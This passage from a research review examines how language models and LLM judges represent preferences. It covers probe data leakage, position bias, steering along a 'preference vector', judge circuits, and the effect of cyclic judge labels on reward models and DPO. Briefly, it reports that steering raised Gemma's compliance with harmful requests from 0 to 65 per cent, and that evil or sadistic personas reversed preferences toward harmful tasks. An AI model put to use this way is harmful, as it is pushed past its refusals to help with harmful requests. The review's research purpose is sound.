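The bonus for the first reply also produced a false finding about training. The evaluator's reported accuracy rose from 83.3 per cent after one pass through the training data to 95.2 per cent after two, then fell to 62.4 per cent after five. Kirin had credited the peak to a training schedule that happened to stop at the right time. When both orders of the replies were scored, accuracy rose from 63.7 to 65.3 per cent without peaking. The bonus had peaked after two passes and disappeared by the fourth.

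The linear probes had a different problem. Each pair of replies gave the difference probe two examples: the preferred reply's activations minus the other's, and the same numbers with their signs reversed. Kirin had split the examples at random between training and testing, so the test set contained sign-reversed copies of training examples. A probe with no constant term that gets one example right also gets its reversed copy right, so it could score well by memorising pairs.

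The same kind of leak pushed the single-reply probe's accuracy below chance. For 74 per cent of the test replies, the other reply from the same conversation was in the training data with the opposite label. The probe had associated features of the conversation with that label, so it tended to predict the wrong label for the test reply. Once Kirin kept both replies of a pair on the same side of the split, accuracy rose above chance.

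The original figures of 84.5 and 21.75 per cent also came from different tasks, choosing from a pair and labelling one reply. The corrected single-reply probe labelled 54.9 per cent of replies correctly, but when Kirin used its scores to rank pairs, 60.8 per cent of the rankings were correct. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, we would expect about 57 per cent of pairs to be ranked correctly. The rest of the improvement probably comes from the shared conversation, which raises or lowers both scores together, so its effect mostly cancels when they are compared. The difference probe was right on 61.5 per cent of the same pairs. It led by only 0.7 points (95 per cent interval −0.2 to 1.7), so the two probes performed about equally well.

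The second version of the paper had introduced an error in the other direction. Kirin cut long conversations to 384 tokens by removing the end, which is where the two replies differ. This made the two texts identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs. Another 34 pairs were already identical, and the scoring rule counted all 649 as mistakes. As a result, the difference probe's accuracy on activations from all four loops was 56.5 per cent instead of 60.6.

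### Does reading both answers together help?

Since linear probes cannot show whether preference depends on the comparison, Kirin trained two small nonlinear networks. One scores each reply separately and subtracts, f(h_A) − f(h_B). The other reads both replies' activations together and computes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(A,B) - g(B,A)\big].$$

Swapping the replies reverses the sign of this score, so the network cannot favour a reply because of its position. But the score need not be the difference between separate values for each reply, so it could represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

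The network that scored replies separately was right 64.9 per cent of the time, and the one that read them together was right 65.6 per cent of the time, a difference of 0.7 points (95 per cent interval 0.0 to 1.4). Before fitting the networks, Kirin had decided to count the lead as real only if the whole interval was above zero, and to rule out a lead of more than one point only if the whole interval was below one. The result met neither condition, so it remains unresolved whether reading the replies together helps. In two secondary comparisons, one using all four loops and the other a further-trained version of Ouro, the differences were −0.3 and 0.0 points, and both intervals were entirely below one.

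For these networks, separate scores captured nearly all the information that a joint reading could extract. But in the main comparison, both networks worked best with the smallest size and the strongest penalty on large weights that Kirin tried, so settings outside that range might have done better. Ouro also processed each reply separately, so its activations for one reply could not contain a comparison with the other. The result may therefore not apply to a judge given both replies in one prompt.

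In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) found similar accuracy on HH-RLHF with other models. Their linear probes, trained on 500 labelled pairs, were right 57 to 62 per cent of the time. On Nectar, another preference dataset, probe accuracy peaked above 75 per cent, so the low figures for HH-RLHF partly reflect the data.

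Galatolo and Beloucif note that HH-RLHF annotators agree only about 63 per cent of the time, and treat this as roughly the highest accuracy a probe could reach. The real limit may be higher. If annotators split about 75 to 25 on every pair of responses, two of them would agree about 63 per cent of the time, but a probe that always predicted the majority choice would match a single annotator's label 75 per cent of the time. The limit is 63 per cent only if annotators always agree on some pairs and split evenly on the others.

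When prompted to pick the better answer, Qwen 3 0.6B scored between 49.6 and 50.2 per cent on three data sets, no better than guessing. A probe on its activations scored 57.7 per cent on HH-RLHF, 75.3 on Nectar and 62.1 on UltraFeedback. Small models can therefore contain information about preferences that a probe can read but the models don't use when prompted. Larger models used more of this information on some data sets. When prompted, Qwen 3 14B picked the preferred answer 89.9 per cent of the time on Nectar, but it was still no better than chance on HH-RLHF.

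### What a convincing probe needs

The mistakes in Kirin's earlier versions are easy to make and easy to check for. Other controls address the harder question of whether a probe measures preference or only something correlated with it.

| Control | Error it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Scoring every pair in both orders | counting a position bonus as preference |
| Keeping both answers of a pair on the same side of the split | memorising pairs |
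| Checking for identical inputs after shortening texts | removing the part that differs |
| Comparing the probe with simple length rules | reading length |
| Comparing it with a probe on a text encoder | reading the content alone |
| Testing it on unseen topics | learning which topics the model likes |

In Kirin's data, choosing the longer reply was right 51.8 per cent of the time. A rule combining differences in length and overall activation size reached 52.9 per cent, and the difference probe beat it by 8.6 points. Length therefore cannot explain most of the probe's success, though the probe may still partly rely on it. Testing the probe on pairs of equal length would be a stricter check.

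A text encoder turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. If a probe on the encoder's output predicts a language model's utilities as well as a probe on that model's own activations, there is no reason to think the second probe reads an evaluation. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B both did better than probes on an encoder with 8 billion parameters. This is useful evidence that the probes on the larger models read an evaluation, but not proof, because those models may simply represent content in more detail.

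The same researchers also tested their probes on topics left out of training. The probes' correlation with the fitted utilities fell from 0.867 to 0.834 for Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 for Qwen, so most of their accuracy did not depend on having seen the topic in training. The study's evil-persona test separates evaluation from content more directly, because it changed the model's preferences but not the tasks.

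Galatolo and Beloucif ran two more checks. When they shuffled the labels for chosen and rejected answers, the average activations of the two groups no longer differed. They also tested Llama 2 on Nectar, a dataset released four months after the model, so the model could not have memorised its labels. The probe was right 78.3 per cent of the time.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained difference probes on UltraFeedback pairs and reported accuracies of 77 to 97 per cent, but these figures may be too high because of how the data were divided. They included each difference and its mirror image, as Kirin had done, and used five-fold cross-validation, which tests each fifth of the data with a probe trained on the rest. They do not state that both versions of a pair stayed in the same fifth. If the versions were separated,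 some probes were tested on mirror images of their training examples, and the reported accuracies are probably too high. Differences in the models and the amount of training data could also explain why the accuracies were higher than those in Galatolo and Beloucif's study, which used the same data set.

### Predicting success

A model can also have readable information about how likely it is to succeed at a task. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small nonlinear probe to predict whether a model's own answer would be correct. The value they wanted to read is

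$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid s_t\,],$$

where s is the question plus whatever the model has written so far, and r is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The probe could predict success to some extent before the model had written a word. It did so about equally well when the researchers removed more than 99 per cent of its inputs and kept only the most important ones, which they call "value neurons".

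Setting the top 1 per cent of these neurons to zero in a single early layer of a 7-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the layer. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. In one of those layers, removing the value neurons changed accuracy on questions that require recalling facts by less than 4 percentage points. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. The drop in mathematical accuracy also doesn't show that the neurons represent expected success, because removing neurons that the model needs for calculation would also lower accuracy.

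Expected success is different from preference. A model may expect to answer an easy question correctly and still prefer a harder one. Before the model starts writing, V is a single number for the question, so it cannot rank two answers. Once an answer is complete, V estimates whether it is correct, so V could serve as a score for comparing answers to a mathematics problem. It would be less useful for choosing between two correct explanations or two jokes, where people's preferences depend on more than correctness.

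## Does the model use an internal value when it chooses?

In at least one language model, steering along a preference direction almost completely controls which of two tasks the model chooses. This is good evidence that something like a value can affect a choice. The evidence about LLM judges is weaker, because the closest study tested ratings and yes/no verdicts, not choices between two answers.

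### What an intervention can show

A probe can read a quantity that the model never uses, so causal evidence has to come from activation patching or steering. *PatchLens* (2026) explains patching with an example. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by the corresponding saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. If it still outputs "Rome", the information that distinguishes the two prompts is somewhere else.

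The same method works on judges. *Beyond Scores* (2026) applies it to LLM judges that rate summaries from 1 to 5, and measures the effect of a patch as

$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

where X can be the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each. Suppose a judge rates a summary 4.5 and a corrupted version 2. If patching one layer raises the corrupted version's rating to 4, the effect is 0.8. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that such results depend on the prompts, the size of the patched part and the measure of behaviour.

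A large steering push in any direction might disturb the model, so researchers also try pushes of the same size in random directions. They also need to check that the steering direction doesn't simply favour an answer label such as "A". *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the part of an incentive direction that was related to the answer letters, then steered models as they chose between two actions in games. The remaining direction still shifted the models' preferences, but only weakly and only in some cases.

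If adding a direction changes a model's choice, the direction is sufficient to influence that choice. A researcher has to remove the direction to find out whether it is also necessary.

### The preference vector

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues did both in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. Their probes predicted utilities with correlations of 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. They trained each probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on 1,000 and tested it on another 1,000. The tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics problems and harmful requests. The researchers call the probe's direction the preference vector.

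They then steered Gemma on 150 pairs of tasks, adding the vector to the activations at the words of one task and subtracting it at the words of the other. At the strongest setting, the vector was 6 per cent of the average size of the activations. Gemma then chose a given task about 99 per cent of the time when the vector was added at that task's words, and about 1 per cent of the time when it was subtracted there. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

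The researchers chose this range of strengths after looking at the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but that can't explain such a large effect. An earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found that steering shifted Gemma's choices by only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where its preference was weak. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. The earlier probe came from layer 31, while the later study found that steering worked best at layer 23 and probes were most accurate at layer 32. The best layer for reading a preference may therefore be too late for steering to change the choice.

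If Gemma compared two values on an interval scale, raising one task's value should have the same effect as lowering the other's by the same amount. But for pairs of harmless tasks, a strong enough push against one task completely controlled the choice, while a push towards it made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that most harmless tasks already have values near a ceiling.

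The effects of the two pushes also don't seem to be additive. Steering only one task changed its chance of being chosen by about 0.5 between the strongest negative and positive pushes, while steering both tasks moved it from 0.01 to 0.99. If two equal pushes added in log-odds, one push should move it from about 0.09 to 0.91. Pooling pairs with different starting preferences would make the expected change somewhat smaller, but probably not as small as 0.5. The preference vector therefore looks more like a value with a ceiling than an interval scale.

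### Readable, sufficient, but not necessary

The vector did not steer Qwen, although Qwen's utilities were easier to read than Gemma's. In a pilot with ten pairs, steering both tasks changed Qwen's choice rate by at most 0.06 across six layers, compared with 0.94 for Gemma. With pushes up to forty times as strong, the change was still only 0.05 to 0.17. Steering may be less effective on Qwen because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. The result still shows that a probe can be accurate without giving a researcher control over the model's choices.

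Gemma doesn't seem to need the vector either. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from every token's activations, Gemma made the same choice on 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. Removing a random direction had a larger effect, leaving 75 to 97 per cent of choices unchanged. The simplest explanation they offer is that other directions also carry the information Gemma uses to choose. New probes trained after the vector was removed still predicted utilities well on topics in their training data, but not on topics left out of it.

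Alternatively, steering may push the activations outside their normal range. Gemma's activations have 5,376 entries, so their component in an arbitrary direction would be about 1/√5376, or 1.4 per cent, of their total size. The strongest push was more than four times that size. If tasks normally differ only slightly along the preference vector, a large push could determine choices that the vector seldom determines in ordinary use.

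The vector affects more than choices between tasks. Adding it while Gemma responded to harmful requests raised compliance from 0 to 65 per cent. This suggests the vector represents a broad signal of approval or willingness, rather than a utility that Gemma uses only to compare options. The experiments also don't rule out that steering makes a task more salient.

All of these experiments concern tasks for the model to perform, not answers for it to judge. A model might choose to write a poem without rating a particular poem highly. There is some reason to expect task preferences and judgments of answers to overlap, because true statements scored higher on the probe than false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations for Gemma and 1.3 for Qwen. But the researchers did not steer a judge as it compared answers.

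### Where the choice is stored

Gilg and colleagues also used activation patching to find where Gemma stores its choice. They ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one run to the other. Doing this at any single layer from 28 to 34 switched Gemma's answer between "Task A" and "Task B" in more than half of cases. Patching had almost no effect up to layer 24 or from layer 35 onwards.

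Steering worked mainly in layers 17 to 26, at the words describing the tasks. Plausibly, Gemma evaluates the tasks there and stores a choice at the end of the message, and later layers use that choice to produce the answer. The patching result doesn't show that Gemma compares two numbers to make the choice.

The activations the researchers copied seem closer to a decision than to a pair of values. Suppose Gemma prefers writing a poem to filling in a spreadsheet, whichever comes first. It answers "Task A" when the poem comes first and "Task B" when the poem comes second. If the researchers copy the activations from the second run into the first and Gemma switches to "Task B", it has picked the position it chose in the second run, even though that position now holds the spreadsheet.

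In another test, patching changed 84 per cent of answers when both runs had the same tasks, but only 31 per cent when the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. They conclude that the activations contain both the position and the identity of the preferred task. The claim about position is well supported, since only position could carry over to unrelated tasks. The claim about identity is harder to reconcile with the poem example, where information about the preferred task should have kept Gemma from switching. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

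### A value that changes with the persona

The same task can have a different value when the model plays a different character. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and wrote a harmless version of each on the same topic. They added a reply that fulfilled each request and read the probe's score at the end of the reply. With Gemma's normal assistant persona, the harmful versions scored 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the harmful versions scored 1.15 points higher.

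With a probe on a text encoder, the harmless versions still scored higher, though the gap shrank from 3.23 points to 1.01. So the content of the conversation, at least as the encoder represents it, is not enough to explain Gemma's reversal.

When the researchers read Gemma's score at the end of the request instead of the reply, the gap shrank towards zero but did not reverse. The same was true of Qwen at both positions. The probe also predicted the evil persona's utilities only weakly, with a correlation of 0.24. Those utilities correlated at −0.15 with the normal assistant's. These results are evidence that the two personas share some information about preferences, but not that one probe can measure both accurately.

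Steering gave a clearer result. Across six personas, steering with the normal assistant's vector moved the average chance of choosing a task from about 5 to 95 per cent. It could make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one, so it wasn't simply making Gemma follow the persona prompt more closely.

A smaller change of context also had an effect. Telling a model that it loved or hated cheese changed both the probe's scores for tasks about cheese and the model's choices, with a correlation of 0.95 between them. These results suggest that the vector measures how favourable a task is in the current context. Gemma may rank tasks consistently within each context but have no fixed utility for each task. If LLM judges work the same way, prompting a judge to act as a strict examiner could change the order of its scores, not just lower them all.

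When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to behave like a sadist, the original assistant's probe no longer predicted its utilities (correlation −0.10). Changing the weights may have altered the direction itself. But *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reported a similar failure in Gemma (correlation −0.16) for a sadistic persona created only by a prompt, so the change of weights may not be the cause.

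Training may also determine whether a model acts on a value it already represents. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) compared four training stages of OLMo-2-32B, steering each one along a direction for positive and negative internal states. The model's choices began to follow the steered state after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The researchers infer that the direction existed earlier and that this training led the model to use it.

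### Do ratings and yes/no verdicts share an evaluator?

LLM judges often give conflicting verdicts when the answer format changes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause inside five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. This example alone doesn't show an inconsistency, because a judge with a single scale could answer "Yes" only for scores above 3.

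The researchers studied judgments of grammar, logical consistency, sentence similarity, the sentiment of reviews and the helpfulness of answers. They used pairs of prompts of equal length, one about an example that deserved a high rating and the other about an example that deserved a low one. For each connection between two components, they multiplied the difference in the sender's activation between the two prompts by how sensitive the rating was to the receiver's input. The product estimates how much the connection contributes to the difference in ratings.

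Such estimates can be misleading, as Nadaf found for reward models, so the researchers checked them by patching. They ran the model on one prompt in a pair and set the most important connections to the state they had on the other prompt. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, patching at most 200 connections reproduced nearly all of the difference in ratings. Patching randomly chosen connections reproduced almost none of it.

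They then repeated the search with yes/no prompts instead of ratings, or with named categories for logical consistency. They call the parts of the network that both formats use the "latent evaluator", and the parts that only one format uses "task formatters". When Gemma-3-12B judged grammar, the searches found 17 attention heads, of which 3 were used in both formats, 9 only for ratings and 5 only for yes/no verdicts.

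Disabling the shared evaluator destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, it generally lowered scores on knowledge tests less than disabling an equal number of random components did, but the drop could still be large. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical knowledge fell from 78 to 48 per cent without the evaluator, and to 20 per cent without the random components. The models therefore use the evaluator for more than judgment, although judgment depends on it more than knowledge does.

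The researchers also found a direction in the model's activations that raises ratings on different subjects. They averaged the difference between its activations for good and bad grammar, then added the result to its activations while it rated logical consistency. Qwen2.5-7B's average rating rose from 2.75 to 4.94 out of 5. In a control on Gemma-3-12B, adding random vectors of the same size lowered ratings in all 20 runs.

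The researchers describe the direction as one-dimensional because a single number controls how strongly they push the evaluator along it, and ratings change smoothly as that number rises. But this method adds a vector to every component of the evaluator. When they changed one learned dimension in a single attention head of Gemma-3-12B, the average rating moved by only 0.4 to 0.5 points, though this was still far more than with random directions.

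### A fragile output stage, or a different judgment?

Feldhus and colleagues argue that the evaluator computes a stable judgment, and that the formatters cause the inconsistency when they turn that judgment into a rating or a verdict. To test this, they saved the evaluator's activations while a model gave a good example a rating above 4, then copied them into a yes/no prompt about a bad example. If the evaluator's judgment doesn't depend on the format, the verdict should change to "Yes", or to "Entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) when the model is judging logical consistency.

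| Model | Grammar | Logical consistency | Similarity | Sentiment | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 99.1% | 100% | 66.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.7%* | 4.0% | 5.1% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0%* | 4.2% | not reported | 0% | 22.2%* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 0% | 7.7%* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 0.7% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 5.3%* |

The figures are the share of verdicts that changed, and an asterisk marks results based on 26 pairs or fewer. The transfer almost always worked for Qwen2.5-7B on four tasks, but it worked in fewer than 1 per cent of cases for Gemma-3-27B on grammar and logical consistency.

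The researchers attribute the failures to the formatters. The logical consistency task has three possible labels, so the influence of the copied judgment may spread over several of them. This could explain why four of the five models did badly on that task, but not why Gemma-3-27B also failed on grammar, which has only two labels. For open-ended judgments, the researchers suggest that larger models have more selective formatters.

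The paper notes that a failed transfer could also mean that the evaluator itself works differently in each format. Its steering results support this explanation more strongly than it acknowledges. Directions computed from ratings of grammar or logical consistency raised similarity ratings to between 4.66 and 4.98 in all five models. Directions computed from yes/no verdicts about similarity did not reliably raise the same ratings, with changes ranging from a fall of 0.78 points to a rise of 0.43.

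The output stage for ratings responded to a push derived from ratings on another subject, but not to one derived from yes/no verdicts on the same subject. Both experiments used the same output stage, so its fragility is a poor explanation for the difference. A more natural explanation is that the evaluator uses different directions to represent a judgment in the two formats.

Copying activations from a yes/no prompt into a rating prompt also mostly failed. The researchers chose yes/no prompts where the model was confident of a positive verdict, and rating prompts where its preferred rating was below 4. In 22 of 24 combinations of model and task, fewer than 7 per cent of ratings rose to 4 or 5. For Qwen2.5-7B, only 0 to 6.4 per cent did, although copying in the other direction had worked for this model. The researchers suggest that the copied signal was split among the five possible ratings.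 Yet steering pushed ratings close to 5 with the same five options.

Even Qwen2.5-7B's successful transfers could result from shared text processing rather than a shared value. The shared evaluator can include early components that process the input text. Copying their activations could make the model process the bad example partly as if it were the good one, and the model could then produce a separate verdict in the yes/no format. The evidence that both formats use some of the same components is therefore much stronger than the evidence that these components hold the same value in both.

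None of the prompts asked a judge to choose between two answers. The helpfulness examples came from RewardBench, which contains pairs of answers, but the judge saw only one answer at a time and either rated it or said whether it was helpful. The prompts about similarity and logical consistency contained two sentences, but asked only how they were related. The study therefore can't show whether a judge that compares two answers rates each one first.

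We shouldn't assume that a model uses an internal value when it chooses. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, steering at the words of the tasks changed Gemma's choices but had no noticeable effect on its ratings of single tasks. Steering at the start of the model's reply changed the ratings in two of three formats. Gemma may therefore use information from different places when it rates and when it chooses, although the steering was weak overall.

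A direct test would put two answers in one prompt, steer only the words of answer A along the rating direction, and check whether the log-odds of choosing A rise by the same amount whatever answer B is.

### Do preferred outcomes motivate better work?

Even if a utility scale predicts a model's choices, the model may not act on it elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They had seven models choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average.

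The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, a model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three LLM judges compared the two texts in both orders without seeing the outcomes.

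If the models wanted the outcomes they preferred, those outcomes should have led to better texts. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could change the quality of their work and that the judges could detect the difference.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first condition | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
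| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The win rates leave out ties, and only 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes had a winner. Appeals for effort produced a statistically clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and writing task, while preferred outcomes did so in none. The interval for preferred outcomes rules out a large average effect, but not an advantage of two or three percentage points.

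Zhou and Ackerman considered whether the differences in utility were too small to matter. The 10 per cent of pairs with the largest differences had the highest win rate, 57.3 per cent, but the win rate did not rise steadily across the other pairs. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays did not help either. The models also had room to improve, because the texts they wrote for preferred outcomes were no better than their ordinary texts, and appeals for effort had produced better texts than those.

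The drop in quality for harmful outcomes suggests that the models took the sponsor's promise into account. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid supporting these outcomes, so the drop may reflect a learned reluctance to help rather than a comparison of utilities.

These results weaken the case for treating fitted utilities as goals that guide a model's behaviour in general, but the model might still use an internal value when it chooses between two outcomes. It might evaluate outcomes only when a prompt asks for a choice, which an essay prompt doesn't. By contrast, Gemma's preference vector affected which task the model went on to complete. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Giving advice and refusing a request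 both involve choosing between options, so a value could plausibly affect them without making the model write better.

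## What happens when inconsistent judgments are used for training?

Training a language model on preferences requires many labelled pairs of answers, and developers often get the labels from an LLM judge instead of from people. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes two early versions of this practice. In Constitutional AI, a model compares two answers under a written list of principles. In a study by Lee and colleagues, an off-the-shelf language model supplied the labels, and training on them gave similar results to training on human labels for summarisation and for helpful and harmless dialogue.

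The developer can fit a reward model to the labels and train a language model to raise its score. Alternatively, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves by fitting an implicit reward, for which *BA-DPO* (2026) gives the formula

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here π is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability before training, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts π to make the predicted choices match the labels as closely as possible. Both methods therefore fit one number per answer, so neither can reproduce a cycle.

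### Fitting scores to a cycle

Suppose a judge chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70 per cent of the time. If the training data contain all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three answers equal scores and so predicts that each answer has a 50 per cent chance of winning any comparison. The best fit has to predict as many wins for each answer as it had in the data. Each answer wins 70 per cent of the time against one rival and 30 per cent against the other, which is half overall, and only equal scores predict that for all three.

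Now suppose the data contain only A against B and B against C. Each comparison has log-odds of 0.85, and the fit adds them. It predicts that A beats C 84 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 30 per cent. Between these two cases, the prediction depends on how often A meets C:

| Comparisons of A with C for each comparison of A with B or B with C | Predicted rate of A over C | True rate | Highest score |
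|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 30% | A |
| 0.1 | 78% | 30% | A |
| 0.5 | 60% | 30% | A |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | none |
| 2 | 42% | 30% | C |

If the data left out the comparison between A and B instead, B would score highest. The judge's preferences are the same in every row, so the learned scores depend on which pairs the developer chose as well as on the judge.

More labels don't solve the problem. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss predicts choice probabilities more accurately as the number of comparisons grows, but they assume that every answer has a fixed utility. When preferences are cyclic, extra labels only bring the network's scores closer to values that depend on which pairs were compared and how often.

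In practice, three answers to the same prompt are rarely all compared with each other, so a cycle would have to occur among kinds of answer. A judge might prefer thorough answers to friendly ones, friendly answers to short ones, and short answers to thorough ones. No single prompt would reveal this cycle, but a network that recognises the three kinds would still have to score them, and the scores would depend on which kinds the developer happened to pair most often.

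The choice of pairs can also greatly change the trained model. Rearranging the implicit reward formula shows that the model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref·e^(r/β). Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift has the same ideal result. If A, B and C start out equally likely and β is 0.5, the scores from the two-pair data lead to a model that gives A 82 per cent of the time, B 15 per cent and C 3 per cent. With β at 0.1, it gives A 99.98 per cent of the time, even though the judge usually prefers C to A. The balanced data from the same judge would leave the model unchanged.

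### Position bias in the labels

A reward model isn't given the order in which the judge read the answers, so position bias can affect it only through the labels. If the order was random, the bias shrinks the score gaps that the reward model learns. The earlier judge had a score gap of 1 between A and B and a bonus of 1.5 for the first slot. A reward model trained on its labels learns a gap of only 0.62. A still scores higher, but the developer needs about 2.7 times as many labels to be as sure of that as with an unbiased judge.

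Even with random order, the reward model can learn a wrong ranking if the bonus varies between pairs. Suppose the judge has no position bias when it compares a third answer, C, with B, and C is better than B by 0.8. The reward model then learns gaps of 0.62 for A over B and 0.8 for C over B. If the data never pair A with C, the model ranks C above A, although A is better.

A fixed order does more damage. A developer might compare a new model's answers with an old model's and always put the new ones first. If the new answers are worse by 1 but the bonus for coming first is 1.5, the judge prefers them 62 per cent of the time. The reward model then learns to reward whatever distinguishes the new answers, such as more bullet points. A fixed order is harmless only if nothing in the text indicates which answer came first, as when both are random samples from the same model.

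Such a false preference is hard to find in the labels alone. *BA-DPO* shows that when annotators favour answers with a certain attribute, the labels determine their biases only up to a common offset. A developer can therefore learn from the labels that one annotator likes bullet points more than another does, but cannot distinguish a bias that all the annotators share from a real preference.

Scoring answers separately doesn't rule out every effect of order. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that strong reward models can favour an option because of its position in a list within the text. A language model trained on their scores could learn the same bias.

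A pairwise preference model reads both answers in order, so it can learn the judge's position bias directly or develop its own. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a pairwise reward model that favoured the second answer after its first stage of fine-tuning, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first about 60 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning brought the average rate at which the reward model favoured the second answer close to 50 per cent. The rate still varied between batches, and the researchers reduced this variation by adding a weight to counter position bias. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to reward a judge during training for giving the same verdict in both orders as well as for being correct.

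### Removing cycles from the data

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ELSPR*, clean the data used to train judges. They represent the comparisons between several answers as a tournament graph, with an arrow from each winner to the loser. They look for strongly connected components, which are groups in which the arrows lead from any answer to any other. A consistent ranking has no such group, because its arrows only lead from higher-ranked answers to lower-ranked ones. If A, B and C form a cycle and D beats all three, A, B and C are a group and D is outside it. The filter removes comparisons that cause cycles and keeps transitive ones, such as D's three wins.

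Judges fine-tuned on the filtered data showed 13.8 per cent less non-transitivity on AlpacaEval. This is weak evidence that they judged better, because a judge trained on fewer cycles is likely to produce fewer. The checks against human opinion are more informative. The original labels matched human preferences for 80.6 per cent of the comparisons that the filter kept and 51.2 per cent of those it removed. People also agreed with one another less often on the removed comparisons (34.4 per cent) than on the kept ones (52.6 per cent).

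These figures show that the filter removes unreliable labels, but also hard pairs. People disagreed about those pairs too, so they may have had no clear winner. A filter that removed close pairs without looking for cycles might work just as well. Researchers could test this by removing an equal number of comparisons on which people or repeated judgments disagree, whether or not they belong to a cycle, and training a judge on the rest.

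Liu and colleagues remove cycles while a language model is being trained. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers and a judge compares every pair. Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), searches for a ranking that contradicts few of the verdicts, then removes those few. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. Finding the best ranking can take a very long time for large groups, so they use a fast approximation.

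Suppose the judge ranks four answers A, B, C, D, except that it also prefers D to A. Every cycle in its verdicts includes that one, so removing it is enough:

| Answer | Wins minus losses, all verdicts | Wins minus losses without "D over A" |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 |
| B | +1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −2 |

Cleaning separates A from B and C from D, which gives the language model more to learn from. But if there are only three answers and they form a cycle, nothing in the verdicts indicates which verdict is wrong. TCR then has to remove one verdict arbitrarily, and it rewards the answers as if they had a clear order. Ordinary win rates would give them equal rewards, as a balanced Bradley–Terry fit does.

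### Do the gains come from removing cycles?

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user queries, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They ran the training five times for each way of turning verdicts into rewards. The table shows the average score on the Arena-Hard benchmark and the standard deviation across runs. GPT-4.1 was the evaluator. The model scored 49.1 before training.

| Method | Score |
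|---|---|
| Win rate, with cycles left in | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Removing random verdicts from cycles until none remain | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reversing random verdicts in cycles until none remain | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| Plackett–Luce scores | 51.5 ± 1.5 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

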